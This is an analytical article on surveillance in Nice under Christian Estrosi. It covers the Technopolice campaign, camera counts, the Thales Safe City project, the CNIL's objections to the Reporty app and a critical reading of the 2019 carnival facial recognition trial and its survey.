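# Technopolice and Nice under Christian Estrosi: cameras, the Reporty app and facial recognition at the 2019 carnival

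## Nice's cameras and Safe City contracts in the public record

Technopolice is a campaign against automated police surveillance in French cities. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association founded in 2008, launched it in 2019 with the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights association. The campaigners consider Nice, a Mediterranean city of about 340,000 people, the leading French example of a "safe city". The security industry and Nice use that term for urban security built on linked cameras, sensors and data analysis.

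Christian Estrosi, a conservative politician, was mayor of Nice from March 2008 to June 2016 and again from May 2017 until 2026. Over those years the city built one of the largest public CCTV networks in France (*vidéoprotection* in French law, *vidéosurveillance* to its critics). In early 2018 it ran a two-month trial of Reporty, a phone app for sending live video to the municipal police. The data protection authority objected to the trial. At the 2019 carnival the city tested facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces. Estrosi has since argued for laws that would allow its daily use.

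### The campaign and the rules it invokes

In the interview *Villes sous contrôle et technologisation du maintien de l'ordre* (Lecoquierre and Tréguer, 2021), Félix Tréguer, a political scientist who has worked with La Quadrature du Net since 2009, traces the campaign to late 2017. He recalls that members of the association read in the press about a "Big Data observatory" of public order in Marseille. French media were then covering facial recognition in China and predictive policing in the United States, but hardly noticed that French cities were buying similar technology. The association wrote to the regulator in January 2018, began publishing on Marseille in March, and first criticized Nice later that year, about a year before Technopolice began.

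The name "Technopolice" was half a joke, but the campaigners discovered that the Interior Ministry already held twice-yearly meetings for police and industry under the same name. In May 2019 the ministry invited them to the next one, on the "social acceptability" of facial recognition, and they attended.

Activists mainly use administrative document requests to obtain a city's contracts, tenders and correspondence with suppliers, then publish what they get. Technopolice's *La police des villes à l'heure de la gouvernementalité algorithmique*, a set of slides from February 2020, describes the campaign's other tools: a public forum where residents, researchers and journalists pool what they find, an online archive of documents, a secure channel for leaks from staff, and lawsuits.

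A contract is good evidence of what a city agreed to and what a company promised, but much weaker evidence of what police officers later switched on. Picaud (2021), in *Peur sur la ville*, combined the campaign's documents with company interviews, brochures and press reports to map which firms had digital security projects in which French metropolitan areas. Nice had the most links of the 18 areas. It came ahead of Greater Paris, which has more than seven million inhabitants to Nice's roughly 540,000. Some of that lead may reflect how closely activists watch Nice, and Picaud warns that her data may miss projects elsewhere. She also describes the political will in Nice as very strong.

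The CNIL, France's independent data protection authority, applies two EU texts adopted in 2016. These are the GDPR, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, and the Police-Justice Directive, which governs personal data that authorities process to prevent, detect or prosecute crime. The GDPR requires an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's rights, before any high-risk processing. Which text applies depends on what the images are for. Métropole Nice Côte d'Azur (2026), the authority that groups Nice with its neighbours, relies on the GDPR's public-interest ground for its road cameras and keeps the images for ten days. According to Picaud, the directive covers the use of facial recognition to identify people in public for security purposes. In 2021 she described this use as forbidden in France because no law provided for it. For ordinary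 cameras, Département des Alpes-Maritimes (2023) cites an article of France's internal security code that allows public authorities to transmit and record street images for one or more of eleven listed purposes. Permission to record may not cover software that analyses the images. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, noted that the CNIL had found that current legislation did not allow an algorithm to monitor school entrances.

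### Counting the cameras

CCTV spread in France from 1993, often on the initiative of local politicians, and Parliament began adapting the law to it in 1995. A national plan with heavy public funding came only under Nicolas Sarkozy's presidency, according to Lecoquierre and Tréguer. During that period, on 8 March 2010, Estrosi, then both mayor and a government minister, presented Nice's urban supervision centre, where municipal staff watch the images. The city had 200 cameras at the time and planned to have 624 by the end of the year: 520 in public space, 42 on the transport network, 32 near middle schools and 30 in cemeteries. The whole system cost more than €7.5 million, of which the city paid €6.4 million, according to *New Urban Supervision Center in Nice*, an article on the local news site Nice-Premium.

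Eight years later, the counts begin to differ. *Application Reporty à Nice* (Roussel, 2018), a written question to the interior minister by a member of parliament from the department, gave 1,950 cameras and a density of 27 per square kilometre, which is consistent with Nice's area of about 72 km². The LDH's figure from the same months was 1,200.

Neither the LDH's figure nor Roussel's came with a breakdown, so any explanation of the 750-camera gap between them is partly a guess. The best clue is *Nice*, an October 2019 page by the French defence and electronics group Thales, which puts the network at 2,510 cameras on 1 January 2019. It also lists 868 cameras on public transport: 520 inside tramcars, 134 on platforms and 214 in underground stations. Including or excluding a group that large can change the total by a third. Other choices matter less but add up. Nice had 300 multi-lens cameras,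 each of which could count as one device or several, and 15 mobile ones. Some cameras belong to the metropolitan authority, not the city. An association may well repeat a figure that is a year or two old.

The density figure also depends on which cameras are counted. Thales gives 34 per square kilometre for 2,510 cameras (the same 72 km² makes it nearly 35), but if the total includes those on trams, about a fifth of the cameras were moving around the city. Cameras per square kilometre is a fair way to compare Nice with itself over time if the definition stays the same, but a poor guide to how likely a person on a given street is to be filmed.

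Later figures keep rising. The Connexion's *People come from all over the world to see our little street* reports 2,700 cameras some months after the carnival trial. Métropole Nice Côte d'Azur's *Police Municipale*, a notice for an event in October 2025, gives "more than 4,000" for the supervision centre. During the 2026 municipal election campaign, Estrosi claimed nearly 6,800, according to Nice-Premium's *Municipal Elections 2026 in Nice*. A few months of installation work probably don't explain the difference. The October figure covers cameras connected to the control room, whereas the campaign figure covers cameras "installed in Nice", which could include other owners' equipment. For the municipal network, "more than 4,000" is the safer figure, or about 56 cameras per square kilometre.

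The number of staff has grown far more slowly than the number of images. Thales describes three rooms, one for the streets, one for schools and public transport, and one for traffic. They have 90 screens in total, or roughly one for every 28 cameras in 2019. The Connexion found up to 20 people on duty at a time, who also took calls and handled requests from other authorities. With 20 on duty, each would have 135 of the 2,700 cameras. Nobody can watch that many, so in practice most of the network must work as a ten-day archive that someone consults after an incident, and as a set of live views that operators call up when they have a reason to look.

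Tréguer reports that the French trade association for CCTV argues that cities lack the operators to watch so many screens, so software should do it. Picaud quotes the head of an image-analysis start-up on the declining attention and limited visual memory of human operators. The industry's proposed remedy is algorithmic video surveillance, software that automatically analyses camera images to flag objects, events or behaviour, with or without identifying people. It was part of the projects that Nice took on next.

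### The Safe City agreement

The first project came from Engie Ineo, which already maintained the city's cameras. Nice-Premium's *The Smart City in the Service of the Safe City* describes a trial that Estrosi announced in 2017 and that was to run until February 2018. A touch-table command post would show police a live map built from cameras, traffic lights, retractable bollards, alert buttons and building access controls.

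The second, larger one was an "agreement for experimentation" with a consortium led by Thales, which the city council adopted in June 2018 despite criticism from part of the opposition. Dubedout (2020), in *Safe City Project in Nice Testing Facial Recognition*, writes of fifteen companies. Thales's own list has fifteen partners, including Thales, but two of them, Inria and Yncréa, are research institutions. The others include Idemia and Gemalto, which work in biometrics and digital identity, and Geol Semantics, which analyses text.

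The project was to last three years. Picaud puts its state support at €10.9 million, partly in grants and partly in repayable advances, from a national investment programme run by the public bank Bpifrance. The money was for the consortium's whole project, which had a second site in the business district of La Défense near Paris, so the figure is not the price Nice paid.

Bpifrance listed the intended markets as city security, school security (with wearable biometrics and video analysis of behaviour), police patrols, command systems, road-safety video and simulation of crowd movement. It said the commercial purpose was to help each partner reach a competitive world market sooner.

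La Quadrature du Net obtained the agreement and published extracts. The extracts outline a scheme in which the partners gather as much existing data as they can and search it for correlations and "weak signals", small signs that mean little on their own. They then write algorithms to understand a situation and "develop predictive capacities", and officials receive the results in a "hypervision and command" centre. The threats covered include natural disasters as well as crime and terrorism. Social media are among the sources. Semantic software was to read the "short and poorly written texts" typical of Twitter to help manage crowds, analyse rumours and "monitor the actions of certain individuals or groups of people".

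That last purpose deserves more attention than the rest because the system must single out particular people or groups to follow their actions, and their posts may well reveal political opinions. Software can estimate how full a square is without identifying the people in it.

La Quadrature du Net's 2018 article on both projects, *In France, Smart City Policing is Spreading Like Wildfire*, argues that the systems would bring predictive policing to France, that cities would come to depend on private expertise and keep buying it, and that the projects were illegal because no specific law authorised them. The article also acknowledges that much of the projects' text is "marketing discourse" meant to attract elected officials, and that the projects were experiments with apparently defined uses. This weakens the first complaint, because if the statements about predictive capacities are sales language,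 they are thin evidence that Nice was about to have a machine that predicts crime. They are still evidence of what the partners wanted to build and what the council was willing to vote for.

The complaint about dependence has better support, some of it from Thales. Pierre Cunéo, the company's head of strategy, regretted that no city was yet asking to "interconnect everything" and that budgets did not allow more. He evidently expected the security contract to lead to others. But Picaud found a scattered market with many suppliers, and more of them in Nice than anywhere else. Nice therefore does not depend on a single supplier, though it may still be unable to run its systems without outside companies.

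La Quadrature argued that because the CNIL had found that the Reporty app lacked a legal basis, larger and more intrusive systems without a law of their own must lack one too. The CNIL did not go that far. Its president at the time, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, answered the association at the end of June 2018 in a letter chiefly about Marseille. She wrote that such systems could clearly create high risks for rights and freedoms, that she had reminded Marseille's mayor of the duty to carry out an impact assessment, and that the CNIL would follow the matter closely. La Quadrature called this laissez-faire and asked for the suspension of all such projects. It had a point about the remedy, because an impact assessment describes and reduces risks but cannot supply a missing legal basis. However, La Quadrature treated the package as one thing, when whether a legal basis was missing would depend on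 each function. A map of patrol positions raises quite different legal questions from a program that reads residents' posts.

In *Bilan Reconnaissance Faciale*, its 2019 report on the carnival trial, the city of Nice first justifies the trial by citing terrorist attacks on public spaces in Europe, France and Nice itself. It also presents itself as a place of experimentation within national and European programmes. Thales argues that police and other services need to share information more easily, and that full-scale tests show what laboratory tests cannot. The case for full-scale tests is technically sound because, as Picaud explains, an image-analysis algorithm performs very differently on a real street, where the light, the clothing and the number of people keep changing, and it needs calibration there. But the people on that street become part of the test, so the legal basis matters even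 for an experiment.

The project's results over its three years are much less clear than its aims. More than a year in, Thales was still writing in the future tense about the innovations its partners would provide, and it reported no results. Picaud still described the project as a demonstrator in 2021. In the autumn of 2025, the metropolitan authority announced that the supervision centre would become an "Urban Hypervision and Command Centre" in a new police building. The wording closely resembles that of the 2018 agreement, but this does not establish that any of the consortium's software is in use there. Given the €10.9 million of public support, there ought to be clearer evidence of what the project produced.

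### Do the cameras reduce or solve crime?

On 14 July 2016 a man drove a lorry through the crowd on the Promenade des Anglais and killed 86 people. Picaud reports, with some reserve, that Sandra Bertin, later director of the municipal police, watched it live on the camera screens. If so, the cameras did their job of showing the event to an operator, but stopping a lorry takes a physical barrier. By 2019 the city had retractable bollards on the Promenade. The failure to prevent this attack does not prove that the cameras are useless, and a single attack cannot show how they affect theft or assault.

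In Nice-Premium's *Back to School 2025*, Estrosi also names the date of the attack as the starting point of the city's security policy. But the camera programme began at least six years earlier. The control room opened in 2010 with a plan for 624 cameras and the stated aim of fighting ordinary delinquency. The dates better fit Picaud's account, in which the attacks sped up experiments with newer technology in a city where security was already a political theme.

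The best-known French findings give little support for using cameras against ordinary crime. Lecoquierre and Tréguer quote a November 2020 report on municipal police forces by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, which found no overall correlation between CCTV and the level of street crime or the share of cases that police solve. They also cite the sociologist Laurent Mucchielli, who reported in 2018 that images played an "important" role, though not always a decisive one, in 3% of investigations into ordinary offences. Tréguer, who is not a neutral source, calls Mucchielli's inquiries independent but necessarily partial.

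Neither finding is specific to Nice. The 3% is a share of ordinary offences, which include many that no street camera could have filmed, such as a burglary on a third floor. The share would be higher among offences committed in view of a camera, but the figure doesn't show how much higher. The auditors complained that statistical studies and independent evaluations were lacking, so their finding of "no correlation" rests on little data.

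Thales bases its case for Nice's cameras mostly on what operators can do with them. They can deter offences, spot them as they happen, guide patrols, and pass recordings to the national police and the gendarmerie. They can also close the embankment roads before a flood or help firefighters find the source of a fire, benefits that would not appear in crime figures. These claims are reasonable, and a count of arrests or of recordings handed to investigators would support them. But that count would not show how many of those arrests the police would have made anyway, through a witness or a nearby patrol.

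Comparing whole cities, or one city before and after, does not solve the problem, because other things change along with the cameras. By Estrosi's account, Nice's municipal police grew from 280 officers in 2008 to 600 in 2026, so a fall in crime could be due to the officers, the cameras, both, or a national trend. Crime can also lead cities to buy cameras. When Estrosi opened the control room, press coverage noted that the department ranked seventh in France for violence and fourth for threats. If places with more crime buy more cameras, cameras and crime will rise together even where the cameras help. A working network can also increase recorded crime, because operators spot offences that nobody would otherwise have reported.

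For the same reasons, the auditors' failure to find a correlation does not prove that cameras have no effect. A better test would compare streets that received cameras with similar streets that did not, before and after installation, and check whether offences had moved to nearby streets. Nice added cameras in stages over fifteen years, which would have made such a comparison fairly easy to set up. Tréguer complains that, in France generally, the authorities do not evaluate CCTV and cannot even say precisely what it has cost.

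## Reporty: the two-month trial and the regulator's objections

In early 2018, Nice tested Reporty, a phone app that let volunteer residents film offences they saw and send live video, sound and the phone's exact location to the urban supervision centre. According to LDH's *Dénonciation on line, la nouvelle brise de Nice* (2018), staff there would handle the images just like those from the city's own cameras.

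The Connexion's *Nice locals asked to film crimes in new police app* quotes Serge Massierra, the city's director of information systems, on why Reporty might help. He says a driver who has just knocked over a cyclist may be in shock and struggle to explain on an ordinary call where the accident happened or how serious it is.

Emergencies like this were the main business of the app's developer, an Israeli start-up also called Reporty, which renamed itself Carbyne around the time of the trial. In Calcalist's *Public Safety Startup Reporty Rebrands as Carbyne*, the company's chief executive describes a business that gives civilians more ways to reach emergency dispatchers. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, chaired the company and had invested about $1 million of the $14.9 million it had raised. Nice also let volunteers use the app to report *incivilités*, a loose French term for antisocial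 behaviour that need not break any law.

The roughly 2,000 volunteers, about 0.6% of the population, were city employees and members of neighbourhood committees or "vigilant neighbours", a neighbourhood watch network. They were hardly typical of the population. They were probably less likely than the general public to use the app carelessly, though people who join a watch scheme may also be keener than most to report others.

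Sources disagree about when the trial began. The member of parliament Cédric Roussel and The Connexion, both writing during the trial, give 15 January. The LDH's *Nice : la Cnil censure le dispositif « reporty »* (2018), a statement from 26 March, gives 10 January to 10 March. The 15th is the better date for the start of filming, though the city may have officially launched the scheme a few days earlier. Two months from 15 January is 15 March, the date the LDH gives for the CNIL's decision. On either set of dates, the trial ran for roughly its full term, so the decision mainly affected what the city could do next.

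### What the CNIL decided

The city had asked the CNIL for an opinion but started the trial without waiting for it. According to Dubedout, the CNIL found that the app was very intrusive, lacked a sufficient legal basis and could not meet the proportionality test. La Quadrature du Net quotes milder wording, in which the CNIL found that proportionality "was not guaranteed". It also strongly recommended a specific law for such tools, because their uncontrolled use created high risks of surveillance and intrusion into private life. The LDH adds that the CNIL pointed to weak safeguards against misuse.

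Unlike "could not", "was not guaranteed" leaves room for a narrower app with better controls. La Quadrature's quotation is probably more accurate. It is a translation, but the association had no reason to make the opinion sound gentler than it was.

The problem of legal basis comes from how French law treats street cameras. Whoever installs them applies for authorisation to the prefecture, the state's office in each department, so the permission covers a known installation with a known operator. A volunteer's phone also records sound, and it belongs to a private person, who decides whom to film and can carry it into a stairwell or point it at a neighbour's window. Residents could already film something in the street and show it to the police, but with Reporty the city recruited the people filming and fed their video straight into a police control room, which made the city responsible for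 the data.

A measure is proportionate if it serves a legitimate aim, nothing less intrusive would do, and its benefit justifies the remaining harm to people's rights. Massierra's road accident meets these conditions fairly well. A dropped mattress or a noisy group of teenagers does not, because a phone call or a photograph would be enough, while live video exposes everyone in the frame to police attention. Nice put both kinds of report in the same app. The sound made the app more intrusive, and the CNIL had similar worries about sound recording elsewhere. Its *Rapport d'activité 2018* records a letter of December 2018 that warned the labour minister about employers who added sound recording to their cameras.

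As a safeguard, the mayor's office gave each volunteer a "manual of ethics". The manual could discourage conscientious volunteers from filming neighbours out of spite, but it could not stop the others from doing so.

Sources describe the CNIL's decision differently. Nice-Premium's *The city of Nice is experimenting with facial recognition* (2019) describes the CNIL as "banning" the app, the LDH wrote that it had "censured" and even "sanctioned" it, and La Quadrature wrote that it had "opposed" it. "Opposed" is the most accurate, because the CNIL was answering a request for advice, not imposing a sanction. Its annual report counts nine public fines in 2018, and none of the nine listed in its calendar of the year was against Nice. The opinion did not in itself forbid the city to continue. But if Nice had gone ahead after the CNIL found no sufficient legal basis, it would have risked a formal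 notice or a fine and given opponents a strong document to use in court. Those risks could easily explain the app's suspension, which the LDH welcomed, without a ban.

### The opponents and Estrosi's defence

Most of Reporty's opponents were more worried about neighbours informing on each other than about data protection law. In January 2018, the LDH argued that people's judgement of what counts as an incivility is too subjective a basis for a report to the police. It also objected to cities taking over police work from the state through a growing number of watch schemes without solid legal safeguards. It said officers on the street would do more good.

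Roussel, a member of President Macron's party, put his objections to the interior minister in February. He said the app turned untrained citizens into security assistants and that witnesses might film when they should step in. He also said people could use it for private revenge in a country famous for quarrels between neighbours. He asked what rules would apply if Nice made the app permanent. The question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2022, apparently without an answer.

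His point about passive witnesses is speculation, and during a violent attack it may be wiser to film and alert the police than to intervene. His point about revenge is stronger, because the person filming chooses when to start, and an operator who receives thirty seconds of video knows nothing about the two years of bad feeling before it.

The leading union of municipal police officers also objected, although its members would have received the reports. La Quadrature quotes the union as saying that it is never "morally right" to hand the public service of security to private entities. The objection overstates the volunteers' role, since they had no power to stop or question anyone, but they did take over part of the surveillance.

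The opposition celebrated the CNIL's decision, and Nice-Premium's *The end of the road for the Reporty app is welcomed* collected the reactions. Patrick Allemand, an opposition politician, called it a victory for individual freedoms. Xavier Garcia of the Socialist Party also complained of wasted public money. Robert Injey, a Communist, quoted Estrosi's response that the decision would benefit terrorists and people who want to undermine democracy. Garcia and David Nakache, who leads the local association Tous Citoyens, replied that Estrosi was confusing terrorism with incivilities.

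They were right about the confusion. Live pictures from a witness could be valuable during an attack, and serious threats can justify more intrusion than minor ones. But that supports an app that volunteers may use only in grave emergencies, not one for reporting antisocial behaviour. Massierra's road accident was a better defence of Reporty than the one the mayor gave.

### La Quadrature's inference

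La Quadrature extended the CNIL's reasoning from the app to larger data projects but passed over a difference between them. Reporty brought in a new kind of image, from a source that the camera rules did not cover, while a data platform mostly combines records that public bodies already hold, and may hold lawfully. The CNIL president's letter about Marseille therefore raised the question of whether the new use of the data was compatible with the purpose for which a public body had first collected it. That question had no real equivalent in the Reporty case, and a project could fail on it without resembling Reporty, or could pass.

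La Quadrature could answer that the two cases carry the same level of risk. The CNIL wanted a specific law for Reporty because the risk of surveillance was high, and its president saw high risks in the data projects too, so consistency would require a law for both. That is a good argument for legislation, but strongly recommending a law does not amount to declaring every comparable project illegal without one. La Quadrature's conclusion did prove right for one function. In the school-entrance case of January 2026, the Conseil d'État ruled that the internal security code does not authorise the systematic, automatic analysis of camera images. The court based its ruling on the text of the code, so the ruling supports La Quadrature's conclusion more than its analogy with Reporty.

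La Quadrature also complained that the controversy over the app "masked" the bigger projects. It is plausible that the app drew attention away from them, since a neighbour with a phone is much easier to picture than a data platform, but there is no good evidence that the city planned this. The local press had reported the Engie Ineo project in July 2017, and La Quadrature admits that it missed the news. The council voted on the Thales agreement three months after the CNIL's opinion, and Dubedout records that Paul Cuturello, a Socialist, denounced the agreement at that meeting.

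### Results, a "relaunch" and later tools

An assessment was due at the end of the trial, but the city does not appear to have published one. It does not appear to have published even the number of reports the volunteers sent, so it is impossible to tell how much they used the app. A useful evaluation would also have covered how many reports concerned real emergencies, how many were mistaken or malicious, and whether patrols arrived sooner than after a phone call. Without this information, neither the city nor its opponents can show whether Reporty helped anyone or led to a wave of denunciations. Even good results might not have applied to a city-wide app, because the volunteers were a selected group and the app would have been open to people with no tie to the scheme.

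In February 2019 Estrosi told a press conference that the city had "relaunched the Reporty experiment" and was working with the CNIL, according to Nice-Premium. There seems to be no start date, group of volunteers or result for a second trial. In the same remark he spoke of working with the CNIL "so that it becomes an experiment", which sounds more like a plan than a trial in progress. His description of the cooperation also calls for some caution, because Nice-Premium reported that the CNIL said publicly that same month that it had held only one meeting with the city about its facial recognition test, on a very tight schedule, and regretted the urgency. Estrosi probably wanted to revive Reporty and had raised it with the regulator.

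The reporting and alert tools that Nice adopted later are narrower, and they separate functions that Reporty had combined. Residents can report everyday nuisances through Allo Mairie, a city app whose terms of use are set out in City of Nice (2025). They fill in a form with a name, an email address, a location and a description, and may add a photograph. The categories include rubbish, drains, parking and natural hazards. Users agree not to send pictures of people or number plates, and in an emergency they must phone the police, ambulance or fire service. The terms describe data handling in two different ways. One clause bases the processing on consent and sets a retention period of six months, while another relies on the public interest and allows reports to be kept for up to 13 months after the city takes up the request.

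Nice returned to live sound and location sharing in 2024 with WaryMe, an alert app for polling stations. Only the presiding officer, or the secretary in the officer's absence, could use it, and the app sent location and surrounding sound only if that person had agreed beforehand. The city kept the data for seven days. Ville de Nice's *Decision de validation*, signed on 13 June 2024, extended the trial from that month's European election to the two rounds of the parliamentary election and confirmed that an impact assessment existed. The city had set up its assessment procedure in November 2018, eight months after the Reporty opinion. The committee that approves the assessments is under the city's own chief executive, so the check is internal. The user's consent does not cover the voters whose voices the microphone may pick up.

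The alert buttons for businesses come closest to Reporty, because they put someone else's live video on the control room's screens. Ville de Nice's *Convention de partenariat relative a la sécurité* (2025) sets the terms for the Victorine film studios, where pressing a button gives the supervision centre live video from 16 cameras that belong to the studios and film only areas open to the public. Staff may press the button for a serious attack in progress, but not for a minor offence or a shouting match. An operator checks the images, calls back if the alarm looks false, and otherwise alerts the national police. The centre may not record the images or watch them continuously. The city sends a warning after three unjustified alerts in twelve months, and a fourth ends the agreement, which is a firmer safeguard than a manual of ethics. The rules on sound are looser, because the clauses on what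 the centre may receive and view cover only images, while the technical annex requires an alert box with a microphone that allows "discreet listening" by telephone.

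## Facial recognition at the 2019 carnival: the trial and what its results can show

On 16, 19 and 20 February 2019, eleven months after the CNIL's opinion on Reporty, Nice's municipal police tested facial recognition at the city's carnival. Ville de Nice's *Expérimentation reconnaissance faciale* (2019), dated 20 June, is the fullest account of the trial and describes it as the first such test on a public street in France. Confidentia, a security company in Monaco, proposed the trial and offered Nice the use of software by the Israeli company AnyVision. The software runs on a city's existing cameras, so the trial needed no further investment.

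### The design

The software finds each face in a camera image and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It then compares this template with those on a watch list of the people being searched for. INA's *La reconnaissance faciale testée pour la première fois au carnaval de Nice* (2019), a television report with a historian's commentary, explains that two templates never match completely, so the user must set a threshold for how similar they have to be to trigger an alert. Lowering the threshold finds more people on the list but also flags more strangers.

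About 50 city employees volunteered for the watch list and supplied photographs. The police entered these in fictitious files of missing, wanted or banned people. Dubedout writes that the database "also included" pictures of such people, which could mean real ones. The phrase is probably a loose description of the roles the volunteers played, because the city states that everyone on the list was a consenting volunteer.

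The public part of the trial used four security gates at entrance E4, out of 46 gates at five entrances. Spectators who agreed to take part received a paper bracelet. Over the four sessions (two of them on the 16th), more than 5,000 people took one, or about 1,250 per session. Between 14,000 and 22,000 people attended each session, so roughly 6% to 9% of them took part. Press reports of 1,000 volunteers date from before the last two sessions.

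Sources give different numbers of cameras. Estrosi's letter to the CNIL of 12 February mentions three, while The Connexion's *Nice Carnival cameras to test recognition software* and the newspaper 20 Minutes give six. The city's report gives no number. The difference may be due to a second test site, a staff entrance in the Jardin Albert I, which appears in Ville de Nice's *Mentions d'information* (2019), the notice for employees who volunteered. The city may also have added cameras in the last few days.

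One test was of access control in a quiet area closed to the public, where people arrived one by one. The software had to pick out accredited staff in a short queue, signal at once that they were on the list, and reject a volunteer who was not. The city hoped this could replace badges and shorten queues. Urban Agenda for the EU (2021), a study of facial recognition in European public spaces, distinguishes authentication, which checks one face against one stored template, from identification, which searches a database. The city classes access control as authentication. But in the city's description of the test, nobody stated an identity for the software to confirm, so the software was searching a short list.

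The other test was to find a person in a moving crowd at E4, live or in recorded images. Volunteers acted as a lost adult, a runaway minor (played by an adult), someone banned from the event, a dangerous person and a person on the national file of suspected radicals. The police ran the test by day and by night, at different distances, and with recent and old photographs. When the software found a match, an alarm sounded in the control room and a box on the screen showed the reason for the search and the action to take. An operator then directed a patrol by radio.

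### "All objectives achieved"

The city reports that the trial met every objective. Each objective was an ability, such as "detecting a person of interest in a moving crowd", with no target success rate, so a single success was enough to meet it. The city's report does not give the match threshold or the number of attempts, misses or false alerts, in which the software wrongly matches a passer-by to a face on the watch list.

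City officials were more specific with journalists, but not consistent. Dubedout records that in August 2019 they said the software had recognised all 50 people in the sample. Rowland writes in *How artificial intelligence is changing security* that the city claimed a 100% success rate, meaning that the cameras found every test subject and "identified no one else". But he also writes that the police were looking for eight volunteers. Perhaps eight people played roles in the crowd and the rest only went through access control.

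Suppose that 50 people each walked past a camera once and the software missed none of them. Software that misses nearly 6% of people would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing this, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 6%. With eight people, the bound rises to 31%. Confidentia's chief operating officer gave Rowland a detection rate of 95% to 99%, depending on the quality of the photograph. At 95%, the software would find all eight people about two times in three, so a perfect score is unsurprising and does little to narrow the supplier's range.

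If the software wrongly matched one face in every 1,000, it would produce 22 false alerts in a crowd of 22,000. If the crowd also included one wanted person and the software found him, 22 of the 23 alerts would be wrong. That may be tolerable if an operator can dismiss an alert by comparing two pictures, but much less so if officers go after a supposedly armed man each time.

The claim that the cameras "identified no one else" could have been the most useful result of the trial. If the software scanned 5,000 spectators without a false alert, the true rate of false alerts would probably be below one in 1,670, which still allows up to 13 in a crowd of 22,000. But the city does not give the number of faces scanned or indicate that anyone kept a log of alerts. The result would also apply only to a watch list of about 50 faces. One of the employees involved wrote that the software would be of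 interest if the city connected it to national files such as those for identity cards, passports and wanted people. Each face added to a watch list creates another chance of a false match, so results from a short list are a poor guide to how the software would perform with a list of thousands.

An Essex University study, cited by Rowland, found that the system tested by London's Metropolitan Police picked out the wrong person 81% of the time. Confidentia believes its own system is more reliable. It may be, but Nice published no comparable figure.

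### The difficult cases

The city's most striking results came from old photographs and identical twins. The software recognised an employee, moving and in profile, from a badge photograph taken 40 years earlier, although a human observer could not be sure it was the same person. It also recognised a man in a crowd at night from a 35-year-old photograph. When the police loaded a photograph of one twin and both walked in together, the software flagged that twin and never the other.

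Each of these results is a single case, and they are hard to reconcile. A face changes a great deal in 40 years, so matching the old photograph probably required a tolerant threshold, at which a twin's face should cause a false alert. The software may be good enough to match the old photograph and still tell twins apart. But the operators may have changed the threshold between scenarios, or the cameras may never have captured a usable view of the second twin's face, since the test took place at night in a moving crowd. The city does not mention loading his photograph and repeating the walk, which would have ruled out that last explanation.

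The carnival was a sensible setting for the trial. OPECST's *Facial recognition* (2019), a briefing from the French parliament's science and technology office, puts reliability above 99.5% in controlled conditions such as airport passport gates, but warns that it is "a different situation altogether" elsewhere. A carnival entrance at night is closer to real police work than a passport gate is. However, people queuing for a security check slow down and tend to face forward, which probably makes them easier to recognise than people crossing a square.

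The staging made the task easier in other ways. The volunteers had no reason to avoid the cameras, whereas one control-room operator expected that wanted people would disguise themselves once they knew about the system. Rowland reports that two volunteers did wear disguises, such as a wig or a false moustache, and that the software found them. The patrols also knew that a target was coming. In one scenario, they looked for a woman described as suicidal after her "brother" sent a photograph by phone. An operator searched the recorded images, and the officers found her in the stands. This was a fair exercise in communication between the control room and the street, but it cannot show how often the software would have found her among people whom nobody had sent there.

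The city asked all the municipal police staff who took part for an "objective report" and attached some of their reports to its own. The attached reports are enthusiastic, and one team wanted the software on every camera in Nice, with emotion detection added later. Another officer had handed out bracelets, played a wanted man and served on the patrol that intercepted the others, so he was judging a test in which he had also been a subject. These accounts are good evidence that the staff liked the tool and that alerts reached them quickly, but weak evidence of accuracy, because a patrol hears about the people the software finds and cannot notice those it misses.

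Later accounts often left out these limits. Marine Brenier, a member of parliament, told the interior minister that the trial had convinced sceptics and demonstrated the technology's effectiveness, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. Urban Agenda for the EU's *Urban Case Study #13* (2021) calls the program "very reliable" without giving a figure, and it comes from a security partnership that Nice helped to coordinate. A later information report of the Assemblée nationale is more accurate, describing French experiments with facial recognition as very limited and hard to draw definitive conclusions from. The city made a similar admission in its own introduction, complaining that without a law on real-world experiments it was "almost impossible" to measure how relevant such technologies are.

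### The survey of 27 February

A week after the last session, about forty volunteers from the city's staff questioned 821 spectators at the same entrance. They read out nine questions that the city had written and filled in the answers on paper. According to Ville de Nice, 87% favoured CCTV and 96.5% wanted facial recognition to be authorised or strictly regulated, while 3.5% wanted a ban. The city concluded that a very large majority wanted the system made permanent with suitable rules.

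The 96.5% combines two different answers. Someone who chose "strictly regulated" might accept the software for finding lost children but oppose it for everything else. The city does not give the percentage for each answer, though it concedes that most supporters made their support conditional on regulation. The questionnaire also offered "no opinion", but the two published percentages add up to 100%, so either nobody chose that answer or the city left it out. The question referred to "such a system" and did not mention making it permanent.

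Retired people made up 52.4% of the sample, and students and "others" under 4%. More than half of the respondents lived outside the region. The city took this to suggest that opinion was similar elsewhere in France, but people who travel to a carnival and walk through its security gates are not representative of the country. The city did not report how many people refused to answer. Respondents gave their views aloud to employees of the authority that had run the trial. Before the question about a ban, they heard that the software could detect in a fraction of a second what "is undetectable to the human eye", and then heard a list of uses that began with finding a lost child.

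Even so, only about 29 of the 821 people asked for a ban, and the wording and the interviewers are unlikely to have hidden a majority against the technology in this group. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that outright opposition was rare among the mostly older carnival-goers who agreed to answer. However, when asked which uses were necessary, 80.3% chose securing a place where people gather, so about a fifth did not choose the use being tested at the carnival they were queuing to enter.

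### The "authorisation"

The city first told the CNIL about the trial on 1 February, fifteen days before it began, and the two met on 7 February. On 12 February Estrosi wrote to the CNIL's president, in a letter that La Quadrature du Net obtained and summarised on the Technopolice forum. He argued that the city had the right to run the test because the municipal police must keep order at large gatherings, and that facial recognition served purposes for which the internal security code already allows CCTV. La Quadrature called the second argument "more than questionable".

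The CNIL replied on 15 February, the day before the first session. It wrote that the GDPR governed the test and that the law did not forbid the system, provided that consent was explicit and free. It noted that the trial excluded minors and that people could use another entrance. It also told the city to update its impact assessment, particularly on data security and how long it would keep the templates.

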